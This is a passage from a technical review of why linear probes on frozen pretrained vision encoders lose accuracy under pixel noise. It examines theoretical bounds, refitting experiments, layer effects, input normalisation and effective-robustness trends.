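| D3 | 0.24 | 5% | 37% | 32 points |
| D5 | 0.40 | 16% | 42% | 26 points |
| D10 | 0.80 | 31% | 46% | 15 points |

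At D1, m/(s k) is 5 for the network trained from scratch and 1 for the probe, so the network makes almost no mistakes while the probe already makes many. The gap between their error rates peaks near s = 0.22 and then shrinks, because the probe is close to guessing while the network is still getting worse.

The real gap was larger, growing by more than 40 percentage points between D0 and D1 when CLIP with a ResNet-50 was compared with the network trained from scratch. Li and colleagues found that it kept growing until the noise was moderate. To produce a 40-point gap at D1, the model needs a k of about 100 for the probe, 20 times the other network's. The ratio is probably lower in the real networks, because a random guess among their ten digits is wrong 90% of the time, compared with half the time for the model's two digits.

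The shape of the accuracy gap is weak evidence for this explanation. Whenever two networks start with the same accuracy and both end near chance, the gap between them widens and then narrows, regardless of why one network's accuracy fell sooner.

The model also leaves out clipping. Li and colleagues limited pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, so noise can brighten a black background pixel but can't darken it. On average, the background brightens by about 0.03 at D1 and 0.16 at D5. This could shift the features of every digit in much the same way, which is a different problem from random scatter.

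For small amounts of noise, the straight-line approximation behind the model works fairly well. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same formula to predict m/k, the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified one, from the noise level at which a network misclassified the image 1% of the time. They then searched for the nearest error with an adversarial attack. For most images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the distance they found was close to the prediction. The approximation is less certain at the high error rates the probes reached.

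### A bound on how fragile a probe can be

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that stable features limit the damage to any linear classifier that uses them. They considered adversarial perturbations r smaller than ε. If L is the expected loss on clean images and L_adv the expected loss under attack, then with probability at least 1 − ρ,

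L_adv − L ≤ C₁ · ‖W‖ · (1/n) Σᵢ max ‖h(xᵢ + r) − h(xᵢ)‖ + C₂ · √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n).

The average in the middle is the encoder's adversarial sensitivity, which is how far the worst allowed pixel change moves an image's features. ‖W‖ measures the size of the classifier's weights. For the usual softmax loss, it is the length of the longest weight vector of any category, and C₁ is 2. The last term accounts for having only n sample images.

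The proof assumes that the final layer is linear, that the n images are independent draws and that the network is fixed in advance. It also assumes that the loss changes by at most C₁ times the change in the scores and never exceeds C₂. It assumes nothing about how the encoder was trained, so the bound also holds for a network trained from scratch.

A second theorem concerns single images. If y is the category the classifier chose and f_j is its score for category j, the answer can't flip as long as the features move by no more than the smallest value of

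(f_y − f_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

over all the other categories j. Both results work in one direction only. Small feature changes guarantee a robust probe, but large ones don't guarantee a fragile one, since they may lie in directions the classifier ignores.

Nern and colleagues then tested an ImageNet encoder whose pre-training had included adversarial attacks to make it robust. They fitted linear classifiers on three other datasets and allowed the attacker to change each pixel by one step out of 255:

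| Dataset | Adversarial sensitivity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (landscapes and streets) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

The encoder was stable on ImageNet photographs, with a sensitivity of 1.27, but about 40 times as sensitive on Fashion-MNIST. Fashion-MNIST is the dataset most like the handwritten digits, with grey pictures of clothing in the same 28-pixel-wide format. A probe that did well on clean images failed completely under attack. This is the closest parallel to the digit result, although the perturbations were adversarial.

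Part of the problem came from having to enlarge the small images to 256 pixels. When Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to only 64 pixels, accuracy under attack rose from 16% to 48%, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 64%. The sensitivity was still 8.2, far above its value on ImageNet.

The bound is very loose. For Fashion-MNIST, it allows the loss to rise by about 213, but the actual rise was 9.4. Penalising large weights reduced that rise to 7.3, as the theory suggests. However, shrinking all the weights together can lower the loss under attack without changing any predictions, so the penalty may not have made the classifier more accurate.

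Nern and colleagues also compared random, ordinarily trained and adversarially trained encoders on images of simple shapes. When the attacker could change every pixel by a small amount, sensitivity was 29.3 for the random encoder, 23.8 for the ordinary one and 2.3 for the adversarially trained one. When the limit was on the total size of the change, the ordinary encoder was more sensitive than the random one (3.15 versus 1.69). Ordinary training doesn't seem to make features stable, but these results don't show that it consistently makes them less stable than random ones. The comparison is also rough because the networks' features may differ in scale.

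### How far evidence from attacks applies to noise

A probe also seems to inherit its encoder's weaknesses. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacked eight ResNet-50 encoders pre-trained on ImageNet. One was trained with labels, and the other seven were self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels, for example by matching altered copies of the same picture. They measured the share of accuracy each encoder lost under attack, first on ImageNet and then with linear classifiers on other datasets.

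The two losses had a correlation of 0.94. The encoder MoCoV3 lost 46% of its accuracy on ImageNet and 51% on the other datasets, while SwAV lost 57% and 60%. For attacks tailored to each image, the correlation was 0.88 with linear probing and only 0.36 after full fine-tuning. This fits the idea that freezing an encoder preserves its weaknesses. But Çağatan and colleagues only compared pre-trained encoders with each other, so their results don't show that a network trained from scratch would have done better.

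A network can be easy to attack and still handle random noise well. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that, for a linear classifier with d inputs, a change in a random direction has to be roughly √d times as large as the worst-case (adversarial) change to flip the answer. ResNet-50 has 150,528 inputs, so √d is about 388. If the noise at D1 is independent in every input, its total length is about 31, but it typically moves the image only 0.08 towards the decision boundary.

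The two kinds of robustness are still related, because for a nearly linear classifier both depend on m/k, but they can improve by different amounts. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise improved robustness to noise more than adversarial training did, while adversarial training did more to increase the distance to the nearest error. The adversarial results make it plausible that a probe inherits sensitivity to noise from its encoder, but they can't be used to predict how much accuracy the probe will lose.

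### Refitting the classifier to find the cause

A large k could come from the encoder or from the classifier. Suppose two features equal +1 for every clean image of a 1 and −1 for every clean image of an 8. A classifier trained on clean images gives them equal weights. If noise changes the first feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second with a standard deviation of 2, the classifier's error is about 16%, the same as for the probe at D1 in the table above. Refitting the classifier on noisy images would put nearly all the weight on the first feature and remove almost all the errors.

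Now suppose noise changes both features independently with a standard deviation of 2. The error is 24%, and refitting the classifier can't reduce it because equal weights are already the best choice. The problem is then in the encoder, because neither feature is reliable under noise.

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, used refitting to separate these two causes. They froze each encoder and fitted one linear classifier on the original training data and another on a small sample of shifted data. The total drop in accuracy under the shift then splits into two parts:

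- **Linear head bias** is the accuracy on shifted images that refitting recovers.
- **Shift sensitivity** is the accuracy on original images minus the accuracy of the refitted classifier on shifted images.

One test joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, every 0 came with a car and every 1 with an aeroplane, so a network could identify the photograph from the digit alone. In the shifted images, the pairing was random. With the original classifiers, the supervised and self-supervised encoders all scored about 51% at naming the photograph, where chance is 50%. With refitted classifiers, the self-supervised encoders averaged 86.1% and the supervised one scored 51.5%. A linear classifier could therefore still get information about the photographs from the self-supervised encoders' features, but not from the supervised encoder's.

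Refitting the linear classifier also raised accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital, from about 49% to 88.1% for an encoder trained to reconstruct images and from about 79% to 86.8% for a supervised encoder. So a linear classifier can cause a large part of the failure on real data too. But none of these shifts was pixel noise, and Shi and colleagues had trained each encoder on the task's own images, so they weren't testing transfer from a different dataset.

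Li and colleagues found that adding D1 images to the classifier's training data made a frozen ImageNet encoder significantly more robust on noisy digits, which is the most direct evidence in this setting that the classifier contributes to the brittleness.

Such a recovery shows that a linear classifier can separate noisy digits using the frozen features, but not that anyone could have found that classifier from clean images alone. It also doesn't show that the original classifier relied on randomly fluctuating features, because refitting can correct a steady shift too, such as one caused by the brighter background. Researchers could check this by refitting only the ten bias terms in the final layer. If that restored most of the accuracy, a steady shift would be the main problem.

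A fair comparison would also use the same noisy images to refit the final layer of the network trained from scratch. Otherwise the probe would have an advantage unrelated to its encoder. If the probe still did much worse after both were refitted, the remaining gap would have to come from the encoders.

Çağatan and colleagues tried to separate the two causes without refitting the classifier, but their results are less clear than those from refitting. They divided the change in direction of the category scores by the change in direction of the features. With linear classifiers, networks with a higher ratio generally lost more accuracy under a simple attack. On CIFAR-10, SwAV had a ratio of 3.1 and lost 79%, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%. They interpret this as instability in the classifier, but in the key to their table they label high ratios as a sign that the encoder dominates.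 The supervised network also lost the least accuracy, 53%, despite having a higher ratio than SimCLR.

### Do probes on CLIP rely on fragile features?

If clean training puts weight on fragile features, removing those features should help. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*. They used a frozen CLIP encoder, a layer that turns its features into concept scores, and a linear classifier that uses those scores. They fitted both the concept layer and the classifier on clean images.

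At the highest severity, ten types of image corruption lowered the average ImageNet accuracy of three such models from 70–75% to 27–35%. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy the most, to 5–9%. The highest-scoring concept changed in 82–91% of the images.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the concept layer, because the cosine similarity between clean and corrupted CLIP features never fell below 0.59. This may understate the encoder's contribution, since a cosine of 0.59 is an angle of about 54°, a large change even before the concept layer amplifies it. But a plain linear probe on the same CLIP features outperformed all three models on corrupted images, so some of their fragility came from the concept layer and wouldn't apply to the digit experiments.

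They then measured how much each concept's score changed under corruption, removed the least stable concepts and retrained the classifier on clean images. On ImageNet, removing 22 to 41% of the concepts raised accuracy at medium severity by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. On CUB, a dataset of bird species with far fewer training images, the gains were 1.8 to 9.5 points. Removing the same number of concepts at random never raised accuracy above that of the original classifier.

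This is good evidence that clean training leads a classifier to use fragile inputs when it has more stable ones available, though it also suggests the effect is modest on ImageNet. The larger gains on birds might mean the problem is worse when the classifier has little data, but the digit task has plenty of data and only ten categories. Zhang and colleagues also needed corrupted images to find the fragile concepts, so their method doesn't show that clean images are enough to avoid them.

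Fitting a linear classifier on clean images doesn't always produce a brittle network, either. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* reports that Gaussian noise lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe on DINOv2, a large self-supervised encoder, by only 4.4 points, to 89.7%. If the encoder's features are stable enough for the task, training the classifier without noise does little harm.

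### Where the encoder becomes sensitive

Refitting the last layer can only recover information that reaches it. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, therefore also fitted linear classifiers on the outputs of earlier layers, using images from corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on CIFAR-100. With vision transformers, it was 1.3 points better on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points worse on CIFAR-100.

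The late layers of the ResNets had therefore lost some information that would have helped with corrupted images, and no linear classifier on the final features could recover it. These networks were trained and tested on the same dataset. For encoders transferred to a new task, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer by layer, module by module* that deeper layers of vision transformers gave worse probes mainly because the pre-training and downstream data differed. Photographs and digits differ a great deal, so a classifier on an earlier layer might handle noisy digits better. The probes in the digit experiments did well on clean images, however, so any weakness in the deep layers did not show up on those images.

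The early layers may have a different problem. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of clean and corrupted images at different points in the training of a ResNet-18. In the early layers, the two sets of features were most similar near the start of training and then became less similar. In deeper layers, the similarity did not decline steadily.

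To test whether this drift reduces accuracy, the researchers trained ResNet-50s from scratch on ImageNet for 90 passes through the data:

| Treatment of the early layers | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2% |
| Frozen early in training | 42.5% |
| Returned to an earlier state, then trained very slowly | 43.1% |

The deeper layers continued to train normally in all three cases, so letting the early layers train fully lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 3 to 4 points. Models with the treated layers were also better at detecting objects in corrupted images. One detector's score rose from 19.9 to 24.3 on corrupted images but fell from 39.8 to 37.9 on clean ones.

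Yang and colleagues conclude that the early layers learn robust features and then lose them. One of their tests gives reason to doubt the first part. They froze the early layers of a ResNet-18 at different points in training, and robustness was slightly better the earlier they did so, even at the very start, when those layers still had random weights. Freezing may therefore help by keeping the early layers from adapting to fine detail, rather than by preserving anything they have learned.

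A frozen ImageNet encoder has fully trained early layers that a linear classifier can't repair, so this effect could contribute to the brittleness on digits. But Yang and colleagues observed it in ordinary training from random weights, so networks trained from scratch on digits might show it too. It could explain the accuracy gap only if training on photographs made the early layers more sensitive than training on digits does. Even then, a loss of 3 to 4 points averaged over many corruptions is much smaller than the gap of more than 40 points at D1.

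Researchers could test this directly by saving copies of an ImageNet encoder throughout pre-training, fitting a linear classifier to each copy on clean digits, and comparing the classifiers' accuracy at D1. If the late stages of pre-training cause the brittleness, the early copies should lose less accuracy to noise, even if they are slightly less accurate on clean digits.

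## The view that input scaling and architecture amplify noise

Part of an encoder's sensitivity to noise comes from its design. Before training, designers choose how many pixels the first layer combines, how later layers shrink the image, and which constants rescale the input pixel values. If these choices amplify noise, the encoder could be fragile regardless of which images it trained on or which classifier uses its features.

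Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, make the most detailed case for this view. They measured the ImageNet accuracy of 1,174 pre-trained models from timm, a public library of vision models, on clean photographs and on photographs with added Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.44, roughly D3 to D5 on the scale of the digit experiments.

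### Four patterns in 1,174 models

Kim and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy before and after adding the noise, then compared models that differed in as few ways as possible. Four features went with a better change in rank:

- **A first layer that combines more pixels.** A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, so here this means larger patches.
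- **A lower input resolution**, such as 224 pixels wide instead of 384.
- **Average pooling instead of max pooling.** Pooling replaces a small window of values with a single number, either their mean or the largest of them.
- **Pre-training with category labels** instead of CLIP's captions, among transformers.

They also trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five datasets of pets, everyday objects, aircraft, birds and cars, and added noise only at test time. Larger first-layer filters and lower resolutions again improved accuracy under noise. Replacing the max pooling near the input with average pooling raised accuracy from 27.3% to 43.1% on noisy aircraft, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on noisy birds.

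### Why averaging over more pixels reduces noise

Averaging k by k pixels in the first layer cuts the variance of independent noise from σ² to σ²/k², just as shrinking a photograph does. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the same average leaves broad shapes almost intact. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan) similarly identifies robust features with the slowly varying parts of an image and fragile ones with fine detail.

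Kim and colleagues proved that the noise energy leaving the first layer is at most C/k² times the energy entering it, where k is the patch width and C is a constant. Doubling the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels therefore cuts this bound to a quarter. Their companion theorem on resolution implies that shrinking a noisy image from 384 to 224 pixels wide, with proper smoothing, leaves about 34% of the noise variance in each remaining pixel.

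Both theorems assume filters that smooth the image. A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, as an edge detector does, produces output with a noise variance of 2σ² and gets no benefit from averaging. Trained first layers usually contain both kinds of filter, so a large first layer can behave as the theorems describe, but not every trained one does.

The effect of pooling on noise can be calculated without assumptions about the learned filters. If nine values are equal apart from independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, their mean has an expected squared error of 0.11σ². Their maximum is always the value that noise has raised the most, so it is too high by 1.49σ on average and has an expected squared error of 2.56σ². The black background of a digit is a uniform region, so max pooling would make it look brighter than it is.

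### Ranks and percentage points disagree about patch size

The evidence on patch size is weaker than the rankings suggest. The models below are transformers of the same size, with labelled pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, followed by full fine-tuning on the usual 1,000 categories:

| Patch width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Points lost | Places gained |
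|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 85.8% | 73.5% | 12.3 | 27 |
| 16 pixels | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 | 65 |
| 32 pixels | 80.7% | 65.3% | 15.4 | 327 |

The model with the largest patches gained the most places but lost the most accuracy, and it was the least accurate of the three under noise. It started in 719th place, so it had more room to rise than the model with the smallest patches, which started in 145th. Kim and colleagues warn against using the size of a rank change to measure robustness, and intend it only for comparing pairs. Even so, these pairs don't show that larger patches preserve accuracy. The ResNet-50 experiments are better evidence that a wider first layer helps.

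The evidence for the resolution pattern is stronger. A very small transformer scored 40.3% under noise at 224 pixels and 30.5% at 384, although it scored higher at 384 on clean images. For a large transformer, the two scores under noise were nearly equal, at 76.6% and 76.2%.

### The normalisation argument

Input normalisation subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. OpenAI's CLIP models divide by about 0.269, 0.261 and 0.276 for red, green and blue, while many transformers trained with labels divide by 0.5 in every channel. Pixel noise η therefore becomes η/0.261 in CLIP's green channel and η/0.5 in the other models.

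Suppose the rest of the network changes its output by at most L times any change in its normalised input. The whole system then changes its output by at most

(L / σ_min) · ‖η‖,

where σ_min is the smallest of the three constants. With L fixed, moving from 0.5 to 0.261 raises this limit by a factor of 0.5/0.261, or about 1.91. Kim and colleagues consider this the main reason CLIP transformers are vulnerable to noise.

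Their main test was to swap the constants. They fully fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP transformer on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, and tested it on images with noise between 0.1 and 0.22. It scored 70.2% with its own constants and 77.3% with the 0.5 constants. A transformer pre-trained with labels on the 1,000-category ImageNet scored 89.2%. The swap reduced the difference between the two models from 19.0 to 11.9 points, leaving most of it unexplained. CLIP's gain is also uncertain, since its score with the new constants had a standard deviation of 5.1 points over five runs.

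The other four datasets confirm that the swap helps CLIP, but the comparison with the supervised model varies a great deal. These are accuracies on noisy test images, in per cent:

| Dataset | CLIP, own constants | CLIP, 0.5 constants | Supervised model, 0.5 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 70.2 | 77.3 | 89.2 |
| Everyday objects | 76.9 | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| Aircraft | 49.1 | 66.0 | 53.6 |
| Birds | 57.7 | 65.1 | 67.8 |
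| Cars | 72.4 | 80.2 | 67.5 |

CLIP beat the supervised model on cars even with its own constants, so its large deficit on pets is not typical, and these results don't show that CLIP is more fragile in general.

### What the constants can and cannot change

Normalisation scales the image and the noise together. At D1, the difference between black and white is 12.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, whichever normalisation constants are used. A network can also undo the scaling exactly. If the inputs are divided by 0.5 instead of 0.261, first-layer weights 1.91 times as large, with an adjusted constant term, produce the same output. The limit rises by a factor of 1.91 only because the calculation holds L fixed, and there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to have the same L.

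Holding L fixed makes more sense when the constants are swapped on a single pre-trained network, at least before fine-tuning changes its weights. But the same swap barely affected the supervised transformer. On noisy pets it scored 89.2% with the 0.5 constants, 88.2% with CLIP's and 87.9% with ImageNet's, which are smaller still at about 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. With the same three sets of constants, CLIP fell from 77.3% to 70.2% and then to 58.4%. The theoretical limit rose by the same factor for both networks, so the constants must matter through some interaction with CLIP's weights.

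The swap may also make fine-tuning work better. On aircraft, it raised CLIP's accuracy on clean images from 61.9% to 73.4%, and lower sensitivity to noise would not explain that gain. Smaller inputs also produce smaller updates to the first layer, which might preserve more of what CLIP learned in pre-training. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The result is also surprising given standard advice. *Input Normalization* (2025), a guide from the makers of the image-processing library Albumentations, recommends always keeping the pre-training constants because the first filters have adapted to them. Full fine-tuning can readapt those filters to new constants but linear probing can't, so the gains on pets and aircraft don't show that new constants would help a frozen encoder.

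### Other causes in CLIP's weights and design

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues looked for other causes of CLIP's vulnerability. They replaced one block of layers at a time with the matching block from a supervised transformer, then fine-tuned on the pets. With ImageNet's constants, the unmodified CLIP model scored 58.4% under noise. Replacing the last block raised this to 60.8%, and replacing only one weight matrix in that block raised it to 63.8%. Replacing the second block lowered it to 18.8%.

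They conclude that the weights matter less than the constants, but transplants are a poor way to test this. A network's layers are trained together, so inserting a block from another network disrupts them. The model with the transplanted second block scored only 40.7% even on clean images. A transplant can fail to help even if the original weights caused the fragility. The appendix also lists 70.2% as the score with the 0.5 constants, but the main results report that score for CLIP's own constants.

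CLIP transformers have an extra layer that rescales each patch's list of numbers to a standard mean and spread before the main blocks. Kim and colleagues trained transformers on ImageNet with and without this layer. Under noise, the correct category was among the model's top five guesses 76.1% of the time with the layer and 69.0% without it, so the layer doesn't appear to be the cause of the sensitivity to noise. Its presence also weakens the normalisation argument, because standardising each patch would remove part of any change in the input's overall scale.

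The researchers acknowledge that they studied only Gaussian noise and that their results may not extend to fields such as medical imaging. They also used full fine-tuning in all their transfer experiments and did not test linear probes.

### Applying the argument to the noisy digits

Li and colleagues did use different constants for the networks they compared. They normalised images for the pre-trained networks with the statistics of the pre-training data, and images for the networks trained from scratch with the statistics of the task's own data. The digits come from MNIST, a standard dataset whose training images have a standard deviation of 0.3081, according to *MNIST mean and std*, a post on the DeepLearning.AI forum. After normalisation, the noise of 0.08 at D1 becomes:

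- 0.08 / 0.224 ≈ 0.36 with ImageNet's constants
- 0.08 / 0.261 ≈ 0.31 with CLIP's constants
- 0.08 / 0.308 ≈ 0.26 with MNIST's own constant

The noise was therefore 1.38 or 1.18 times as large for the pre-trained networks as for the network trained from scratch. The true factors may be smaller, because the MNIST standard deviation is for digits 28 pixels wide and Li and colleagues enlarged them to 224. Smooth enlargement blurs the edges of the strokes, which lowers the standard deviation. If it fell by 10%, to 0.277, the noise for the network trained from scratch would be 0.29, almost the same as for CLIP.

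Factors this small can't plausibly produce a 40-point change. In the earlier two-digit model, multiplying the noise s by a factor r raises the error from Φ(−m/(s k)) to Φ(−m/(r s k)). For any margin m and sensitivity k, the increase is at most about 4 points when r is 1.18, 8 points when r is 1.38, and 15 points when r is the full 1.91. The limits would differ somewhat with ten digits, but the calculation also overstates the effect in one respect, because it amplifies the noise without amplifying the digit.

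The digit results allow a rough check that doesn't depend on this model. Between D0 and D1, the CLIP ResNet-50 lost 42.7 points and the accuracy gap grew by more than 40, so the network trained from scratch lost fewer than three. CLIP scored 55.4% at D1 and 35.9% at D2, which has twice the noise. If the gap was still growing at D2, as Li and colleagues' description suggests, the network trained from scratch must have scored about 76% or more there. It would then have scored much higher at D2 than CLIP did at D1, even though doubling the noise is a far bigger change than any difference in the constants.

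The pre-trained networks also differed widely from one another. The table shows how many points each linear probe lost between D0 and D1, on the digits and on the photographs of 15 bird species. The transformers use patches 32 pixels wide.

| Frozen encoder | Scaled noise at D1 | Points lost on digits | Points lost on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 0.36 | 58.6 | 5.0 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
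| ImageNet transformer | 0.36 | 28.7 | 5.4 |
| CLIP transformer | 0.31 | 9.1 | 2.3 |

Normalisation can't account for two differences in how much accuracy the models lost. The two CLIP encoders had the same normalisation constants, yet one lost more than four times as much accuracy on digits as the other. The ImageNet ResNet-50 lost 58.6 points on digits but only 5.0 on birds, with the same weights and constants.

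Architecture could explain some of the first. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) likewise found that object detectors with similar encoders had similar robustness to degraded images. But architecture doesn't explain the accuracy gap well, because Li and colleagues compared pre-trained networks with networks of the same general design trained from scratch. CLIP's ResNet-50 differs from the standard one, but its average pooling near the input should have made it more robust to noise.

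### Enlarging the digits also enlarges the noise

The order of Li and colleagues' preprocessing steps may matter more than the constants. They describe adding noise to the original images and then resizing them to 224 pixels, which turns each noisy pixel of a 28-pixel digit into a blotch about eight pixels wide.

The standard ResNet-50 has first-layer filters seven pixels wide, so each one is narrower than one original pixel. Averaging within the filter would remove almost none of the noise. If the noise had been independent at full resolution, the same averaging would have reduced it from 0.08 to about 0.011. A 32-pixel patch covers 16 original pixels, so averaging over it would reduce the noise to about 0.02. This could help explain why the transformers lost less accuracy on digits than the ResNets. The smaller losses on birds could be partly due to photographs needing little or no enlargement,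 which keeps their noise fine-grained.

The network trained from scratch received the same blotches, so enlargement alone doesn't explain the accuracy gap, but enlargement combined with pre-training could. An encoder trained on photographs may treat an eight-pixel blotch as real texture, and its frozen filters would pass it on. Training only on enlarged digits never requires a network to respond to detail smaller than a stroke. Adding the noise after enlargement rather than before would test this explanation. If the pre-trained networks then lost only a few points of accuracy at D1, their brittleness would be specific to coarse noise.

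### CLIP's fall in rank is not a loss to training from scratch

Kim and colleagues' ImageNet results may seem to support the finding that pre-training makes networks brittle, because CLIP transformers fell in the ranking under noise. In percentage points they do the opposite. These transformers all have 16-pixel patches and an input 224 pixels wide:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Change in rank |
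|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, from scratch | 79.2% | 62.2% | 862nd to 487th |
| OpenAI's CLIP, then full fine-tuning on ImageNet | 85.3% | 67.1% | 182nd to 340th |
| ImageNet-21k, then full fine-tuning on ImageNet | 84.5% | 71.2% | 257th to 192nd |

Fine-tuned CLIP fell 158 places in the ranking but was still 4.9 points more accurate under noise than the transformer trained from scratch. Noise lowered CLIP's accuracy by 18.2 points and the from-scratch transformer's by 16.9, a much smaller difference than the rank changes suggest. The transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k lost 13.3 points and was 9.0 points more accurate under noise than the one trained from scratch. OpenAI's CLIP model nearly matched the ImageNet-21k model, reaching 70.8% under noise, after an intermediate round of fine-tuning on about 12,000 ImageNet categories.

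The models' training differed in ways besides their starting weights, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of pre-training. Still, both pre-trained transformers continued to outperform the one trained from scratch under noise at least twice as strong as at D1. Unlike the probes on digits, the pre-trained transformers had all their weights fine-tuned, and their task was recognising photographs.

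## The view that pre-training normally adds robustness

Fine-tuned transformers stayed more accurate on noisy ImageNet photographs than one trained from scratch, as most researchers would expect. Li and colleagues themselves describe pre-training as one of the most effective known ways to improve how neural networks generalise. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) also cites Hendrycks and colleagues, who reported that pre-training helps with adversarial examples and wrongly labelled training data. But most of the evidence comes from natural shifts, in which the test images are unaltered photographs, drawings or video frames from a new source.

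### CLIP's advantage on natural shifts

CLIP provided the strongest early evidence that pre-training adds robustness. According to OpenAI's 2021 announcement, *CLIP*, the zero-shot model matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled training photographs. It also closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap", the difference between accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on images from elsewhere. If a standard network's accuracy fell from 76% to 36%, the accuracy of a model with the same benchmark score and a gap 75% smaller would fall only to 66%.

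OpenAI suspected that ordinary ImageNet networks do well partly by learning patterns that hold only in ImageNet. A zero-shot model can't do this because it isn't trained on ImageNet. To test the idea, OpenAI fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven other test sets did not improve.

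The accuracy expected under shift, β(x), rises with ordinary accuracy x, so a classifier that gains ten points on ImageNet and none under shift has lost effective robustness. CLIP's robustness advantage shrank as OpenAI's researchers fitted its classifier on more labelled photographs. With the full training set, CLIP was about as robust as the best earlier ImageNet models. Li and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers on a full set of clean images, so they were not testing the zero-shot model that CLIP was known for. Linear probing can evidently remove most of CLIP's advantage, and Fang and colleagues later traced that advantage mainly to CLIP's training images. But these results give no reason to expect a probe to do worse than a network trained from scratch.

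### Why shifted accuracy usually follows ordinary accuracy

Effective robustness is a useful measure only if models without extra training data follow a predictable trend. Taori and colleagues checked this with 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. For 78 standard models trained only on ImageNet, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well (r² = 0.95). Most techniques meant to increase robustness left models on or near the trend.

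Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but the gains were uneven. On tests with new photographs, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and models trained on a billion Instagram photographs gained 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images fell 0.23 points below the trend. On the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, the largest gain was 29.1 points.

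*Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues, evaluated more than 3,000 models on a wider range of tasks and found similar lines for new versions of CIFAR-10 and for satellite photographs from later years. On both tasks, networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned were more accurate on ordinary and shifted images than networks trained from scratch, but they stayed on the same line, so pre-training added no effective robustness. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the pre-trained networks followed a separate, higher line.

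A simple model accounts for the straight lines. Suppose the images of two equally common categories form Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

Φ( θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ) ).

If a shift multiplies the means by α and the spread in every direction by γ, it multiplies the number inside Φ by α/γ for any choice of weights. All the classifiers therefore lie on one line with slope α/γ when both axes are scaled by Φ⁻¹.

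Gaussian noise with standard deviation s breaks this pattern, because it adds the same variance in every direction and changes the accuracy to

Φ( θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²) ).

Two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can differ widely in accuracy under pixel noise. The one that relies more on directions in which clean images barely vary loses more accuracy. When Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a linear fit between clean and noisy accuracy was poor for ordinary Gaussian noise (R² = 0.44) and much better for noise with the same covariance as the images (R² = 0.93). Effective robustness is therefore an unreliable measure for pixel noise, and a large gap between two networks with equal clean accuracy is less surprising than it would be under most natural shifts.

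### Which pre-training images help on wildlife photographs

*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) examines what produces the gain on iWildCam, where the task is to identify 182 species and the shifted test photographs come from cameras that supplied no training images. The researchers pre-trained networks on altered versions of ImageNet and on other datasets, fine-tuned them on about 129,000 wildlife photographs, and compared the resulting trend lines. They measured performance with an F1 score that counts rare species as much as common ones, instead of accuracy.

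| Pre-training data | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 25,000 images | Clearly better than training from scratch |
| 5,000 images | About the same as training from scratch |
| ImageNet with 5 broad categories instead of 1,000 | Lower than with 1,000, but still well above training from scratch |
| Only objects or only animals, about 600,000 images each | About the same for both |
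| Four times the categories, with a quarter of the images in each | No change |
| Fractals, which are computer-generated geometric patterns | Above training from scratch, but well below photographs |
| 150,000 realistic images generated by Stable Diffusion | About the same as with real photographs |

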